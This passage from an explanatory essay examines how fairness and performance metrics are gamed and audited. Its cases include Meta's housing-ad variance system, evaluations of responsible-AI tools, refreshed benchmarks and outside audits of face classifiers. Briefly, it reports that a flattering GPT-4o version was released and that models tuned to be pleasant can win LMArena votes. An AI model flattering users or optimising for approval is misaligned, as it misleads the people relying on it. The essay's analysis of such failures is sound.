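Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads at $20 per ad and labelled only one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta may reject a housing ad that lacks the label.

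The system changed who saw the ads. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance for race fell from above 10 per cent without the system to below 10 per cent with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the system's effect, because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them from the average audience of the ads that had the system on. But the shift is clear even without that estimate, as Black users made up 60 to 65 per cent of the audience for the hair-product ad without the system and 43 to 44 per cent with it.

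Ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12 per cent. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Philosophers call this levelling down, where a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. The agreed metric measures only shares, so it could not show this.

Imana and colleagues point out two other ways to meet the targets without helping many people. First, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero if men and women are each half of the eligible audience. Second, the targets are based on the share of ads that comply, regardless of how many impressions each ad receives. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could have met the 81 per cent target for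 race among ads with more than 1,000 impressions without changing how most impressions were delivered. The researchers did not find that Meta had done so.

In October 2023, Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without agreed targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55 to 60 per cent Black, much closer to the result without the system, and its variance stayed above 10 per cent. The test was small, with one ad and three audiences, but it compared the same company's use of the same technology with and without a binding threshold, and the technology worked much better with one. This is unusually direct evidence that a measurable objective can change the system itself.

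Neither Guidehouse nor the researchers measured whether the change helped anyone find a home. The loss of reach was also avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost to the advertiser.

### Do responsible AI tools work?

Companies also voluntarily adopt tools such as checklists, fairness software and templates for documenting data. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that evaluated 27 of these tools. Most of the evaluations were small qualitative studies of usability, conducted outside real workplaces. Few examined whether the tool caused the change it was meant to bring about. The analysis covers only published evaluations, so companies may know more than they have disclosed.

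A tool can be pleasant to use and change nothing. Suppose the lender's developers have a fairness checklist. A usability study would ask whether they understood the questions. An effectiveness study might give the checklist to ten of 20 development teams, chosen at random, and have outside testers measure the age gap in the models that all 20 build. If the gaps vary between teams with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the standard error of the comparison is

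2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.9

so the trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 2.5 points or more. Few companies have 20 teams doing similar work, which helps to explain why such trials are rare. Berman and colleagues suggest that the field should copy education research, where a US government clearinghouse reviews the evidence on teaching methods. Individual companies could then pool small trials that would prove little separately.

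Two years later, Kim and colleagues still described most approaches to evaluating AI systems as lacking evidence of usability and effectiveness. Their own method is a form of assurance, a term they borrow from accounting, where it means examining both a company's records and how the company produced them. They rely on the premise that better processes lead to better systems, which they call widely accepted, but they acknowledge that confirming it would take long studies in several fields. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of responsible AI in production, and most of those studies did not measure effects over years of use either.

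The comparison of paired ads comes closer to a proper trial than any of these evaluations because it includes results with and without the intervention. It also shows why measuring several outcomes is worthwhile, since researchers who measured only variance would have judged the system a success.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

There is good evidence that hidden or refreshed tests can detect inflated scores. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some language models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The lender's sealed sets of loans serve the same purpose. But fresh questions do little against over-optimisation. Visitors to LMArena type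 new questions every day, and a model tuned to be pleasant can still win their votes.

A second metric for the same concept works better there, as long as the two have different weaknesses. Two metrics that both count arrests as crimes, for example, are little help. If Meta had also had to report how many people each ad reached, the Justice Department could have seen the levelling down. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach instead of impressions, checking large and small ads separately, and guarding against a fall in total exposure.

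The company must also decide in advance what to do when metrics conflict. OpenAI knew its expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model.

The evidence for outside evaluators is stronger than for most remedies, and some of it concerns actual improvements. An audit published in 2018 found that three companies' software for classifying the gender of faces made the most errors on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' software after those results came out and added two companies that the first audit had left out.

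| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not audited | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not audited | 22.5% |

Two unaudited companies are a small comparison group, and nobody had measured their earlier error rates. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so some of the improvement could be specific to that benchmark. Even so, such large drops in error rates at all three companies are hard to explain without the publicity.

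What an outside evaluator can find depends on its access and independence. Guidehouse had totals for every ad but no cost data and no test ads of its own. Imana and colleagues could choose their own questions but had to guess Meta's baseline. The comptroller had the power to review the city agency's checks and found 16 more possible violations than the agency had. A lender that hires an auditor should give it enough data to rerun the tests and let it publish unfavorable results.

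Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pragmatic auditing* that an auditor who only checks a system against the developer's own definition of quality will miss the blind spots in that definition. They endorse a proposal to make developers justify in writing why their system is good enough to use, which gives the auditor assumptions to challenge. They also want auditors to add their own tests where the standard ones look inadequate, though this makes audits harder to compare.

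There is little direct evidence for scheduled reviews of the metrics themselves, but the Meta settlement shows the risk of not having them. Its targets rose twice in 2023 and then stayed the same until the settlement ended, even after Meta had passed all of them. A yearly review could have tightened the thresholds or counted people instead of impressions. It would also have let Meta argue for easier terms, so an outsider should take part. Benbouzid and colleagues propose starting a new audit on a schedule or after an event such as using the system in a new social setting.

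Publishing a list of what nobody measures is the least tested remedy and takes the least effort. For Meta's ads, the list would have included the number of people reached, the cost to advertisers and the results for job ads. For the loan model, it might include ethnicity, the effect of a refusal on a borrower's life, and people who never applied. Critics can use the list to decide where to look first, though it doesn't prevent gaming. A company could treat it as permission to leave those things unmeasured, so each entry should have an owner and a date for reconsidering it.

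### Are crude metrics better than none?

Crude metrics can be worth using because the alternative is usually no metric at all. Before 2022, outsiders had shown that Meta's ad system skewed audiences by race and sex, but Meta had no numerical target to meet. Variance is a flawed measure, but using it still changed who saw ads with the housing label. Critics could also examine the formula and show that one woman seeing an ad 100 times would satisfy it, which they could not do with a promise to deliver ads fairly. The error rates for face software were also crude, since they divided everyone into two skin tones and two genders, but they led companies to fix real faults.

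The opposing case is that a weak metric can take the place of scrutiny. Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to stop using a hiring tool if its bias audit shows bad results, but a candidate who learns that an independent auditor has checked the tool may reasonably assume that someone would have. An employer can answer a complaint by pointing to a ratio of 0.83, even if the ratio leaves out hundreds of applicants and is based on a cut-off the employer doesn't use. Without an audit, the employer would have had to address the substance of the complaint. Guidehouse correctly found that Meta had complied, but readers could easily take the finding to mean that more people were seeing housing ads.

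False assurance is the greater danger when a company chooses the metric, reports the result and faces no consequence for a bad result. The hiring law comes close to this, because employers decide whether it applies to them and it sets no failing ratio. The Meta settlement at least attached a legal duty to its numbers. The same danger applies to the perplexity-based limit that Kaplan objected to. If AI companies could meet that limit by adjusting the metric, the public might stop asking for tests of what their models can do.

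The lender's description of the result affects whether people question it further. Readers are more likely to ask what remains untested if the lender reports that "the gap in wrong flags was 1.4 points on past loans, and we haven't tested for ethnicity" than if it describes the same test as "independently tested for fairness."
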